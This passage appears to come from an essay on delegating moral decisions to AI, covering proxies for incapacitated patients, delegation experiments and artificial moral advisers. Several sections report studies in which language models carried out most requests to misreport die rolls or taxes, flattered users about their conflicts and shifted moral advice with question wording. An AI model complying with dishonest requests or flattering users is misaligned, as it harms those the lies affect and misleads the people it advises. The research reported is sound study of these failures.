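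How serious these objections are depends on how people use the prediction. If it is evidence, doctors and relatives consider it alongside everything else they know. If it is a default, they follow it unless someone gives a reason not to. Rid and Wendler's weak and strong defaults differ in how good that reason must be. If it is the final decision, nobody at the bedside may overrule it.

| Objection | Evidence | Default | Final decision |
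|---|---|---|---|
| A prediction is not the patient's choice | Hardly applies | Applies if the prediction overrides a directive | Applies unless the patient authorised it |
| The output may rest on population patterns | Applies if readers can't see its basis | Applies more strongly, because a guess becomes the starting point | Applies fully |
| Predicting text is not predicting choices | Calls for testing | Calls for tests against relatives' accuracy | Calls for the most demanding tests |
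| A moral agent must own the decision | Hardly applies | Applies if people approve it without thinking | Applies fully |
| Clinicians may feel bound by advice | Applies most strongly | Applies less, if the rules for disagreeing are clear | Doesn't apply, because the prediction is openly binding |

Using a prediction only as evidence carries the greatest risk that advice will become a command without anyone noticing, even though it may seem the safest option. With a default, doctors at least know how much weight the prediction carries and on what grounds they may depart from it. The default's strength could also vary with the evidence, so that a prediction backed by Alice's recent message would count for more than one based on her age and shopping habits. For someone with no relatives, a doctor would still be responsible for reviewing the case and deciding whether to follow the default.

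Making the prediction final is easiest to defend when the patient asked for that. But Hubbard and Greenblum's algorithm would have sole authority over patients with no proxy or directive, who are the least likely to have authorised a person or a machine to decide for them. Failing to opt out does not count as agreement if the patient never heard of the arrangement.

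## People who hand a tempting or painful choice to a machine

A competent person can tell an AI proxy what to do, so nobody has to guess what they would want. But their own interests may now distort the decision. For example, an employee who would profit from an inflated expenses claim also decides whether to use an AI agent and how to word its instructions. Other choices are painful, and people can avoid making them by handing them to a machine.

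Researchers have tested both situations with real money. They began with human delegates, and many of their ideas about machines come from those experiments.

### Shifting blame to another person

Many of the experiments use a dictator game, in which one player divides some money and the other has to accept the division. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, had players repeatedly either decide how much to share or hire an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. A player who hired an agent could end up with most of the money without personally refusing to share it.

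In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) measured how much blame a delegate takes. Groups of four players shared 20 points worth about $2.40 each. Player A could choose a fair split of 5 points each, or an unfair one that gave 9 points each to A and B and 1 point each to two recipients. A could also leave the choice to B, who would gain just as much from the unfair split. Afterwards, one recipient could give up a point to take up to seven points from the other players.

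When A chose the unfair split directly, recipients took an average of 4.27 points from A. When A left the choice to B and B chose the unfair split, they took only 1.31 points from A and 3.96 from B. Delegating also had the highest expected payoff for A, at 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. Many players seem to have anticipated this, since 56% delegated when recipients could punish, compared with only 17% when recipients could not.

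Bartling and Fischbacher also proposed a measure of responsibility that makes A's excuse precise. Before anyone moves, the unfair split has some probability, which depends on how people usually play. A move can raise that probability, and a player's responsibility is their share of the total rise. Let *a* be the share of A players who choose the unfair split themselves, *d* the share who delegate, and *b* the share of B players who then choose the unfair split. The initial probability is *a* + *db*. If A delegates and B chooses the unfair split, A's share of the responsibility is

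(*b* − *a* − *db*) / (1 − *a* − *db*).

In the experiment, *a* was about 17%, *d* about 56% and *b* 40%, so the initial probability was about 39%. Delegating raised it only to 40%, and B's choice then raised it to 100%, which makes A about 2% responsible. Recipients, however, gave A about a quarter of the punishment that fell on the two players. They may have expected people to play differently, or they may have blamed A for not guaranteeing a fair split when A could have.

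In another version, A could delegate to a die that had a 40% chance of picking the unfair split. Recipients took 2.98 points from A when the die picked it, compared with 4.64 when A picked it. Delegating to a die therefore spared A about 36% of the punishment, while delegating to a person spared A about 69%. An AI agent responds to the situation as a person does, but as with a die, nobody can take points away from it.

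Blame can shift even to a delegate who has no power to do better. *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl, 2013) found that recipients punished selfish dictators less for acting through an intermediary, even when using one made a fair result impossible. Recipients punished the intermediary more when it picked between two unfair outcomes than when the dictator picked one directly, but not when the intermediary merely started a random draw. People may blame an intermediary because it appears to choose, as an AI agent does when it gives reasons for its choices.

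People also want to think well of themselves, whether or not anyone can punish them. They have "moral wiggle room" when they can act selfishly while the link between their action and the harm stays unclear. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Kuang, Dana and Weber gave players in a dictator game several ways to leave that link uncertain, and the players became significantly less generous. In one version, players could easily avoid learning how their choice affected the other person. They chose not to know, which someone who only wanted a fair result would not have done, and fair behaviour became rarer. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed this result in a double-blind experiment.

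### Cheating by rule, by example and by goal

A machine that accepts vague instructions might offer the same kind of wiggle room. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this in 13 experiments. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and reported each one, earning from 1 cent for a reported 1 to 6 cents for a reported 6. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60. The sums are tiny, but earlier research has linked cheating in this task to fare-dodging on public transport and deceptive selling.

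In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program in one of three ways. One group wrote rules for which number the program should report for each of the six possible rolls. A second group chose one of three sets of example reports to train it on: one honest, one with occasional cheating, and one in which every report was a six. A third group set the program's goal on a seven-notch dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

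| How participants reported | Honest participants | Honest if everyone had chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% | close to 0% |
| Wrote a rule for each roll | about 75% | close to 0% |
| Chose one of three training sets | about 50% | 33% |
| Set a goal on a dial | about 15% | 14% |

Nobody in the first study could choose whether to delegate, but in a second study of 801 people, those in the three program groups could. About half delegated, whichever method they had, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study. The low rates therefore don't depend on dishonest people being the ones who choose to delegate.

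Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to the moral discomfort of giving a dishonest order. A person has to spell out the lie to write a rule turning every 2 into a 6, but can leave it to the machine by turning a dial towards profit. In *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, the researchers compare the rule to telling someone how to lie on a tax form, and the dial to telling them to "minimize my tax burden" and ignoring how they do it.

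The dial result needs some caution, as the last column of the table suggests. The researchers counted participants as honest only if they turned the dial all the way to "maximize accuracy", so a person who picked a notch at random would have counted as dishonest six times out of seven. Part of the drop from 50% to 15% may therefore come from the number of dishonest settings. It can't all come from that, because between a third and a half of participants chose full cheating, at least about twice what random choice would produce, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. The main findings also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into categories, and when they relabelled the ends of the dial.

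The researchers hadn't expected honesty to fall when people wrote explicit rules. About a quarter of these participants cheated, even though their rules left no doubt about what they wanted the program to do. They may have found cheating easier because they had to face the decision only once. Eight of the ten rolls were below six, so a participant who reported the rolls personally and wanted the full 60 cents had to lie eight times. Writing the rules took a minute, and the program then made all the false reports.

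The researchers asked participants how guilty and responsible they felt, among other things, but found no clear pattern in the answers. So the moral-cost explanation fits participants' choices, but little direct evidence about their feelings supports it.

Training data can also spread responsibility across many people. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, varied how much each person's choices influenced an algorithm trained on them. When each person had less influence, the share of selfish choices rose. Each person can reason that the result hardly depended on them, an excuse similar to the one available to a player who delegates to B.

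Vague goals can cause trouble outside the laboratory too. The Max Planck Institute gives the example of a ride-sharing app whose pricing algorithm encouraged drivers to move in order to create a shortage and raise fares, rather than to meet passenger demand. Probably nobody told the algorithm to do that. The example shows how a profit goal can lead to misconduct, but not whether anyone at the company chose the goal for that reason.

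### Agents that do as they are told

Because people can instruct a language model in ordinary words, as they would a human assistant, Köbis and colleagues could compare the two. Each of 390 participants wrote one instruction for a human agent and one for a chatbot, both about the die-roll task. By the participants' own account, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. The researchers found no evidence that participants asked machines to cheat more than they asked people.

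Participants in the dial experiments could instruct only a program, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of using a machine from the effect of giving a vague order. A manager who tells a human assistant to "get the best result you can" may feel much the same comfort.

However, the machine agents complied with requests to cheat far more often than the human agents did. Another 975 people acted as human agents and could earn a bonus for doing what the instruction intended. When participants asked for full cheating, 42% of the human agents complied, while OpenAI's GPT-4 complied in 93% of cases. In a further test of four models, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each carried out 98% of such requests, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. The gap between people and machines persisted when the researchers swapped the instructions meant for each, so the wording doesn't explain it.

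Even if people ask for no more cheating than before, the amount of cheating can still grow. Suppose people delegate a task *n* times, ask for full cheating in a share *q* of cases, and the agent complies in a share *c* of those. The number of fully dishonest reports is

*n* × *q* × *c*.

Replacing the human agents with GPT-4 raises *c* from 42% to 93%, which more than doubles the total. Cheap and convenient agents probably raise *n* as well. A vague interface may raise *q*, although a program that accepts only a dial setting differs from a chatbot.

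An obedient model is faithful in the way Hubbard and Greenblum wanted a surrogate to be, and the die-roll task shows how that can go wrong. A human agent who reports the true rolls is being unfaithful to a principal who asked for sixes. The agent's scruples are a kind of third-party interest, and they protect whoever the lie would harm. Removing the agent's interests from the decision also removes this protection and leaves the principal's interest unopposed.

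### A tax return and a warning

The die-roll task has no visible victim, so Köbis and colleagues repeated the comparison with taxes. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income, and 35% of whatever they declared went to the Red Cross. This time participants wanted slightly more cheating from machines: on average, they intended machine agents to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents 85.0%. The gap is small, but two percentage points of undeclared income across a whole country would mean a lot of lost tax.

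When participants asked for no income to be declared, the machine complied in 61% of cases and the human agents in 26%. The machine and the human agents each refused completely, declaring the full income, in 35% of cases. The difference in compliance arose because 39% of the human agents declared part of the income, while the machine did so in only 4% of cases. Many people who were uneasy about the request seem to have partly complied, which reduces the harm but is still dishonest.

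The researchers also tried to stop the models from cheating by adding warnings. One was a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, and another was a reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest. The strongest was a ban: "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances." They placed each warning either in the system instructions, which the company running a model normally writes, or at the end of the participant's message.

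In the die-roll task, GPT-4 usually reported honestly after any of the six combinations of warning and placement. The three newer models still complied with most requests to cheat, except when the flat ban came at the end of the participant's message. That combination also worked best in the tax task. There, the other warnings also led to mostly honest reports from every model except Llama 3.3 when they came at the end of the message.

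Someone who wants to cheat won't add the ban, so the provider, an employer or a tax authority would have to insert it. They would also have to foresee what people might lie about. This is easy for die rolls, where the only possible lie is to misreport the roll, but an expenses claim offers many, such as describing a private dinner as a meeting or listing a taxi ride that nobody took. Köbis and colleagues find the result discouraging because a general instruction to be honest would be much easier to apply everywhere.

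All four models date from 2023 and 2024 and have since been surpassed, so the 98% figure is a poor guide to what a current model would do. Even among these four, progress in responding to warnings was not steady, since GPT-4 was the oldest and responded best. Köbis and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained the newer three more strongly to please users, a tendency related to sycophancy. The results for people should stay relevant longer, because they concern how people respond to a dial or a set of rules.

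After doing the task themselves and delegating it, 74% of participants in both the die-roll and tax studies said they would prefer to do it themselves in future. That preference was strongest among honest participants, so the people who keep delegating may be disproportionately those who want to cheat. In a separate experiment, participants saw agents' past reports before choosing one. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

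### A painful choice with nothing to gain

Some people want to delegate decisions even when they have nothing to gain from the outcome. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) reports two experiments in which 5,639 participants chose between two charities and could not gain any money from the choice. If participants did nothing, $5 would buy a mosquito net to protect one child from malaria. If they intervened, $7 would instead buy vitamin A for seven children. Both charities can save lives, and the researchers told participants that an independent evaluator ranked both among the best. The researchers paid out the donation for about one participant in ten.

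Before choosing, participants could delegate the decision, in which case they would never learn which charity got the money. Half of them could delegate to an AI and half to another participant, whose own choice the researchers would copy. In the first experiment, with 800 people who were mostly students, 17% delegated to the AI and 6.75% to the person. In the second, with representative samples in Germany and the United States, 27.8% delegated to the AI and 18.32% to the person.

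Earlier research had found that most people dislike machines making moral decisions, but those studies mostly asked about hypothetical cases or decisions that somebody else had to make. Hüholt and Szech's participants had to make the decision themselves or delegate it, and they were more willing to delegate to an AI than to a stranger. Most people in every group still kept the decision, so the result doesn't show that people want machines to make their moral choices.

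The students' reasons are more informative as counts than as percentages. In the first experiment, 68 participants delegated to the AI and 27 to a person. Wanting to hand over responsibility was the reason given by 13 people in the AI group and 12 in the other. But 30 people in the AI group said the AI would make a better decision, while only one person said this about a human delegate. Most of the extra delegation to AI therefore came from people who said they trusted its judgment.

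They had no evidence for that trust, because Hüholt and Szech had told them nothing about how the AI worked. It was a neural network trained on the choices of participants who had decided for themselves, so it imitated roughly the people the delegators could have relied on anyway. Deferring to a better-informed chooser can be sensible, as when a donor follows a charity evaluator's advice, but these participants couldn't know whether the AI was better informed.

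Hüholt and Szech think some of the trust was self-serving. They suggest that people who want to escape a hard choice persuade themselves that the AI is good at making it, which is easy because the AI's workings are obscure. To test this, the researchers told some participants in the second experiment that the choice was real and others that it was hypothetical. All participants rated AI's ability to make such decisions from 1 to 5. Among those who could delegate to an AI, the average rating was 2.81 when the choice was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Among those who could delegate only to a person, it was 2.47 in both cases.

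Delegation followed a similar pattern. When the choice became real, delegation to the AI rose from 25.92% to 29.74%, and delegation to a person fell from 20.67% to 15.93%. The researchers hadn't predicted the fall. They suggest people may think that if a human is going to decide, they should do it themselves.

These results fit self-deception, but the higher ratings could also be an honest inference from the set-up. Participants who learn that university researchers will let an AI direct real donations have some reason to think the AI is competent. Participants in a hypothetical exercise have less reason to think so, and those who can delegate only to another person have none. The effect is also small, and the average rating of 2.81 is still below the middle of the scale. Self-deception may have made people somewhat less sceptical of the AI, but few can have become very confident in it.

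Participants who delegated reported feeling 0.76 points less responsible on a five-point scale, and the difference was 0.24 points larger when the delegate was an AI. This doesn't establish whether delegating made them feel less responsible or whether people who already felt that way were more likely to delegate. Participants who found the choice very difficult delegated 41.0% of the time, compared with 16.8% for those who found it very easy, so indifference doesn't seem to be the main motive.

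Wanting relief from a painful choice can lead people to neglect the interests of those the choice affects, even though it isn't an ordinary conflict of interest involving money or advantage. A donor who wants above all to stop thinking about dying children has no reason to check whether the machine chooses well. Similarly, a relative at a bedside may welcome a predictor because it relieves some of the guilt that surrogates often feel. That relief is a real benefit, but it makes the relative a poor judge of how well the predictor works.

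### Paying in time for a go-between

Most of the programs in these experiments made or reported the decision. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman (2025) tested whether an AI can relieve people of responsibility when it only carries out a decision. Participants divided $10 between themselves and a recipient, and could have ChatGPT complete the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. Using ChatGPT made the experiment take much longer, but about 35% of participants still used it, and they gave the recipient significantly less.

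Participants with a more generous disposition were significantly more likely to involve ChatGPT. Such people would normally be expected to give more, so the lower gifts do not seem to be the result of selfish people choosing to use the AI. Tontrup and Sprigman argue that generous people have the most to gain from a go-between because keeping the money troubles them more.

Another group used an ordinary computer program that followed the same steps, to check that ChatGPT's apparent agency mattered and not just the extra distance from the recipient. Participants were also more likely to bring in ChatGPT if they held it more responsible for the payment. This is relevant to whether an AI agent is more like a die or more like a person. If people see it as able to bear responsibility, it can take some of the burden from them, even though it loses nothing by doing so.

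It is less clear whether other people accept the excuse. Hüholt and Szech cite an experiment in which observers punished people less for a bad outcome if they had delegated the task to a machine rather than a person. In another, observers rewarded people less for delegating to a machine. An employee who blames an AI agent for an inflated claim might therefore get some sympathy, but might also be asked why she used one.

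### When people program a machine to be fair

Earlier experiments suggest the opposite. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018), in *Social decisions and fairness change when people’s interests are represented*, found that people who programmed a machine in advance to act for them behaved more fairly than people who dealt with the other side directly. The title of an earlier paper by the same researchers, *Increasing Fairness by Delegating Decisions to Autonomous Agents*, states the same conclusion. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* extends the idea to a game in which group members must together contribute enough to avoid a shared loss, though according to the paper, results with artificial agents seem to depend on the context.

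Timing may explain much of the disagreement. A person who bargains directly sees a sum of money and may want to grab it, or may react angrily to a mean offer. A person who programs a machine has to decide what counts as an acceptable offer before any offer exists, which favours general principles such as fairness. In the die-roll task, however, acting in the moment discourages cheating, because the person has to look at a 2 and type a 6. Distance from the act can therefore reduce temptation or shame, and its effect on behaviour depends on which was stronger.

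How explicit the instruction is also matters. People programming a negotiator have to specify what it should accept and offer, just as some participants in the die-roll task had to write a rule for each roll. Those participants were far more honest than the ones who used the dial, but about a quarter still cheated, so explicit programming in advance doesn't guarantee good behaviour. The nature of the task may explain the remaining difference in behaviour. Planning a negotiation requires thinking about the other side, who has a claim to a share, while participants planning for the die-roll task think only about a researcher's budget.

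The Senate's rules on blind trusts favor general aims over specific instructions from the senator. General aims are safe there because the senator doesn't know which investments the trustee holds, and because the trustee has its own legal duties. But a participant who turns a dial to "maximize profit" knows exactly where the profit will come from, and the program has no duties to anyone else.

Behaviour also depends on who can see the instruction. In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, recipients saw whether A or B had chosen the unfair split, and A players used this by letting B choose. If recipients could also have read a private note from A telling B to be unfair, delegating would probably have protected A much less. Written instructions to an AI agent are this kind of note. Köbis and colleagues mention that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people, which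 could discourage explicit requests to cheat.

Keeping a record helps less if the instruction is vague. An auditor can catch an employee who wrote "report every taxi ride as a business trip," but not one who wrote "get back as much as I'm entitled to." An employer could design the agent so that it requires the employee to state the purpose of each expense and stores the answers without being able to change them. The employee could still lie, but would have to do it in writing, one expense at a time, which is closer to the condition in which 95% of participants were honest.

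The fairness that de Melo and colleagues observed may also be fragile. Mell, Lucas and Gratch found that people's views about which tactics a representative should use could change, often dramatically, after they interacted with an artificial agent. A person who first programs a fair negotiator could therefore later program a much less scrupulous one.

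## An impartial AI adviser for a person's own moral choices

Someone who doesn't want to hand over a moral decision can ask a machine for advice instead. For example, a woman dividing an inheritance with her brother might describe the family's circumstances to a program and ask what would be fair. She still decides, so the program is an adviser rather than an AI proxy. Unlike people who delegate to escape responsibility, she remains answerable for the result. She hopes for a less partial opinion than her own. Philosophers described an ideal source of such opinions long before anyone proposed to build one.

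### The ideal observer and the artificial adviser

In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed a theory of what moral statements mean. Roughly, to call an action right is to say that an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, for instance with approval. Firth gave this observer six features, which Giubilini and Savulescu adapted into a software design in *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2017).

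| Feature | Firth's ideal observer | The artificial moral adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Omniscient | Knows every non-ethical fact | Gathers the facts that matter to its user's principles |
| Omnipercipient | Can imagine and use all those facts at once | Processes far more information than its user could |
| Disinterested | Favours no particular person or thing for its own sake | The same, unless the user instructs it otherwise |
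| Dispassionate | Emotions don't affect it | The same, though it may advise on which emotions are appropriate |
| Consistent | Judges the same way when the facts are the same | Gives the same advice for the same principles, facts and request |
| Normal in other respects | Otherwise resembles an average person | Isn't a person, but has a normal person as its user |

The biggest change from Firth's observer is that the adviser applies the user's own moral principles. Firth's observer has to know every non-ethical fact, because a list of the morally relevant ones would already assume an answer to what morality is. A working program needs such a list, and Giubilini and Savulescu derive it from the user's principles. The advice therefore tells the user what she ought to do if these are her principles, whereas Firth's observer makes judgments that don't depend on anyone's opinions. Giubilini and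 Savulescu think their version better respects people's autonomy.

They argue that people often fail to meet their own standards. A shopper who cares about hens may choose eggs by the picture on the box because she can't research farms in the store. An app that finds restaurants serving humanely raised meat already helps with such choices. Users who couldn't state their principles could answer questions about particular cases, and the program would work out rules from their answers. They could also choose a ready-made version, such as a Catholic adviser programmed with help from experts in Catholic doctrine.

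Critics of Firth objected that his ideal observer lacks emotion, which many people think morality needs. Giubilini and Savulescu reply that emotions mainly serve two purposes: they replace calculations people have no time for, and they draw attention to what matters in a situation. They expect software to do both with less prejudice. They concede that software can't replace the feeling of approval that may be part of accepting advice, and that people also need emotions to act on the advice. They also suggest adding sensors to warn users about their physical state, since one study linked low blood sugar to aggression in married couples.

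### Dividing an inheritance

Suppose the mother left $300,000 and no will. The daughter had lived with her and looked after her for four years. The daughter believes that a child who provides care deserves payment for it, and that large gifts from a parent count as advances on the inheritance. She values her care at $60,000, and her brother once received $30,000 towards a flat. By her calculation, she should get $195,000 and he should get $105,000.

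An adviser could ask whether she had received any gifts herself. She had lived in the house without paying rent, which saved her $40,000. Her own principles require the siblings to take out the payment for care, add both their gifts back to what remains, divide the total equally and subtract from each share the gifts that person already received. If *E* is the estate, *c* the value of the care, *b* the brother's gifts and *s* the sister's, her share is

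(*E* + *c* + *b* − *s*) / 2.

This comes to $175,000, which leaves $125,000 for her brother. The adviser has moved $20,000 to him without questioning anything she believes. Under the formula, every extra $1,000 she claims for her care brings her $500, so the adviser should compare her $60,000 figure with what local carers charge.

The adviser could also catch an inconsistency. Perhaps she said, when her cousins were dividing an estate, that children should inherit equally no matter who did the caring. The adviser could remind her of this, but she could restore consistency by changing either judgment, so the reminder alone wouldn't settle which one to give up. She keeps $175,000 if she decides that she was wrong about her cousins and gets $150,000 if she decides that she is wrong now.

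The adviser would have even less to flag if she had always believed in paying for care because she expected to be the carer. Her principle mentions no particular person, and many people who gain nothing from it also hold it. A program that takes the principle as given will apply it impartially, and the result will favour her. Giubilini and Savulescu go further and accept that an adviser told to put its user's interests first is still working as designed, though its task may no longer count as moral.

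To limit the damage, they would have experts install basic moral filters, for example to stop the adviser from recommending killing or stealing. Claiming $175,000 instead of $150,000 would pass any such filter. A stricter filter might catch it, but then the experts would be deciding what is fair between siblings. Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) point out in *Artificial Moral Advisors* that even simple filters are not neutral. A ban on racial discrimination could block a user who wants to favour minority-owned businesses. Filters that apply to everybody also require a way to decide what a whole group thinks, a problem that designers of kidney allocation systems have also faced.

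Liu and colleagues' deeper objection is that people don't have a fixed set of principles to enter. What people value shifts with their experiences and with how a choice is described, and they never have an unbiased moment in which to record their true values. The sister's principles may depend on when she enters them. If she had entered them before her mother fell ill, neither sibling would have known who stood to gain, much as people who program a negotiator in advance don't yet have an offer in front of them. But four years of nursing may also have taught her how hard caring for someone is on the person who does it, and an adviser that held her to her earlier view would ignore that. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether she has learned something or adopted a belief because it benefits her.

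Giubilini and Savulescu also suggest that people close to each other could share an adviser. If the brother entered a preference for equal shares and the program averaged the two answers, the sister would get $162,500. But averaging rewards exaggeration, since she could gain another $5,000 by raising her claim for care from $60,000 to $80,000.

### How often chatbots side with the user

Giubilini and Savulescu described software that didn't exist. People now take their quarrels to general-purpose chatbots, which don't require them to state their principles and receive only one side of the story. Researchers can measure whether these chatbots are impartial.

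Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models for sycophancy in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They used 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest actions, and 2,000 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other users vote on who is to blame. The verdict had gone against the poster in all 2,000 posts.

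The models' answers described the post's writer as not at fault in 51% of these cases. The models endorsed 47% of the harmful or dishonest actions. On ordinary requests for advice, they endorsed the user's action 48% more often than people did. People endorsed 39%, and the researchers report the models' results as differences from that rate, so the 48% seems to mean percentage points. That would put the models' rate at about 87%.

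That last comparison leaves out replies that took no clear position, so only 885 of the typical model's 3,027 replies to requests for advice counted. In an earlier preprint of the research (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), models still endorsed users far more than people did when the researchers classified the other replies in different ways. The human rate in the Reddit result is 0% only because the researchers picked posts with a guilty verdict, and some individual readers would surely have sided with the writer.

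A model might also be lenient towards everyone rather than favour the person who asks. One way to check is to present the same conflict from both sides. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) tested four newer models this way in November, using 1,000 pairs of stories. In each pair, Reddit users had blamed one party. A model counted as morally sycophantic if it cleared the narrator in both versions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 43% of pairs through the public website and 82.3% through the programming interface for developers.

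Most of the comparisons went the other way, with more sycophancy on the public websites. The researchers also scored the models on whether they validated the user, softened criticism and accepted the user's description of events. The largest gap was an odds ratio of 7.56, which means that if half the replies through the developers' interface showed a behaviour, 88% would show it on the website. Most research uses the developers' interface because it is easier to automate, so published rates may understate how much flattery the public gets. But Klem and Peters cite earlier tests in which GPT-4o flattered users more through the developers' interface, so researchers can't simply adjust the published rates upwards.

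### What flattery does to a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then tested whether sycophantic replies change what people do. In two experiments, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four conflicts from Reddit and read an AI reply that either supported them or agreed with the Reddit verdict. In a third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. All participants then rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair things, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows the difference in ratings between the supportive and critical chatbot groups, in points on a seven-point scale.

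| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Among those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support. Neither a friendlier tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI changed these judgments.

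None of the experiments had a neutral adviser for comparison. Cheng and colleagues explain that they left one out because participants often took neutral replies as support. In the live chats, the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to treat the participant's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. The half-point gap could therefore come from flattery making people stubborn, criticism making them contrite, or both. Nobody had judged who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The experiments show that people move towards whatever verdict the chatbot gives.

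*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) does include a neutral AI, which presents several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, and two of its studies add an AI that challenges the user. The paper is about how people come to feel about talking to each other, and harm of that kind develops more slowly than the harm from a single failure to apologize.

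Participants preferred the flattering chatbot. They rated its replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and those in the live chats were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. They also trusted its morals more, and many described it as fair or objective, so users who want an impartial opinion seem bad at recognising one. In the experiment that measured perceived objectivity, flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought their adviser was objective.

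This preference gives the provider a stake in the advice. A chatbot has nothing to gain from a family quarrel, but its provider gains when users come back, and developers train models partly on which replies people like. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that collections of preferred replies used for such training reward flattery. A model can therefore learn to tell the sister she deserves to keep more of the estate because users in her position rate such replies higher, even if no one at the company wants her to keep it.

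### Answers that depend on the wording

Language models also have biases that favour no one. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) examined two of them in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. One is omission bias, a preference for doing nothing even when acting would do more good. The other is a yes–no bias, in which the model's advice depends on whether the question is worded so that agreeing with a course of action means saying "yes" or "no".

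*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the four studies. In the first, 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) answered 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems about cooperation. The second, with 474 new participants, reworded the dilemmas to check whether phrasing alone changed the answers. The third used everyday conflicts modelled on Reddit posts. In the dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did, and both biases also appeared in the everyday conflicts.

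404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports how people and models answered questions about helping others, such as whether to leave an unpleasant job that benefits many people. Human participants chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before. On the Reddit-style conflicts, reversing the question shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, while the models' shifts ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points.

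A preference for inaction isn't always a mistake, because many people think that causing harm is worse than allowing it. But an adviser is supposed to apply its user's principles, and a user who cares only about results would get advice based on a different morality. The yes–no bias is harder to excuse, since no moral theory makes the right action depend on how someone phrases the question.

Together, the two biases can help a self-interested user. Suppose the sister wonders whether to mention the $40,000 she saved in rent. If the model leans towards "no", the answer is likely to be "no" whether she asks if she has to tell her brother or if it would be wrong to keep quiet. Both answers favour silence, and so does the model's tendency to favour doing nothing. She could get the opposite advice by asking whether silence would be fair, but because she chooses the question, the model's bias can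 serve her interests even though the model has no stake in the answer.

The fourth study suggests that the biases come from chatbot training. A version of Llama 3.1 without this training didn't show them, while the version trained as a chatbot showed both strongly. Maier told Dolan that training models on what companies and users consider good behaviour seems to have caused the problem. This comparison covers only one family of models, so other developers' training may have different effects. The studies also didn't test whether biased advice changes what people do.

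Other researchers have found similar effects. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models for a tendency to agree, but found that they leaned towards answering "no", whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) changed models' answers just by relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

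This problem has not simply disappeared in newer models. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) collected 1.35 million answers to 20 dilemmas from ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, some of them run both with and without extended reasoning. Reversing a question changes several things at once, so Huang separately varied the word "yes" or "no", which answer was listed first, and whether the answer approved or rejected the proposal. Huang measured each effect on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias.

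Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had the largest overall bias, at −0.91. Most of this came from an aversion to the word "yes", and the rest from the order of the answers. Extended reasoning reduced the bias by 0.70. GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost unbiased when Huang only reversed the question, at −0.08. But it had a preference of 0.42 for whichever answer approved the proposal, even when the answers were plain letters, and a company that tested its adviser only by reversing questions would have missed this.

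Huang also avoided the problem fairly easily by letting the models state their decisions in their own words and having a second model classify them. The models then committed to a decision in 97.5% of cases, and their decisions closely matched ratings that Huang had collected separately on a numerical scale. A user could likewise describe her situation and ask what to do, instead of asking a yes-or-no question. This would help with the format of the answer, but she could still describe the situation in her own favour. Huang's results don't show whether newer models still prefer inaction.

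### Acting rightly on another's word

Even if better training removed all these biases, some philosophers would still object to relying on the adviser. Suppose the sister follows accurate advice and gives her brother $125,000. When he asks why he isn't getting half, she can only say that the program recommended it. This is moral deference, which means adopting another's moral judgment on trust, without understanding the reasons for it.

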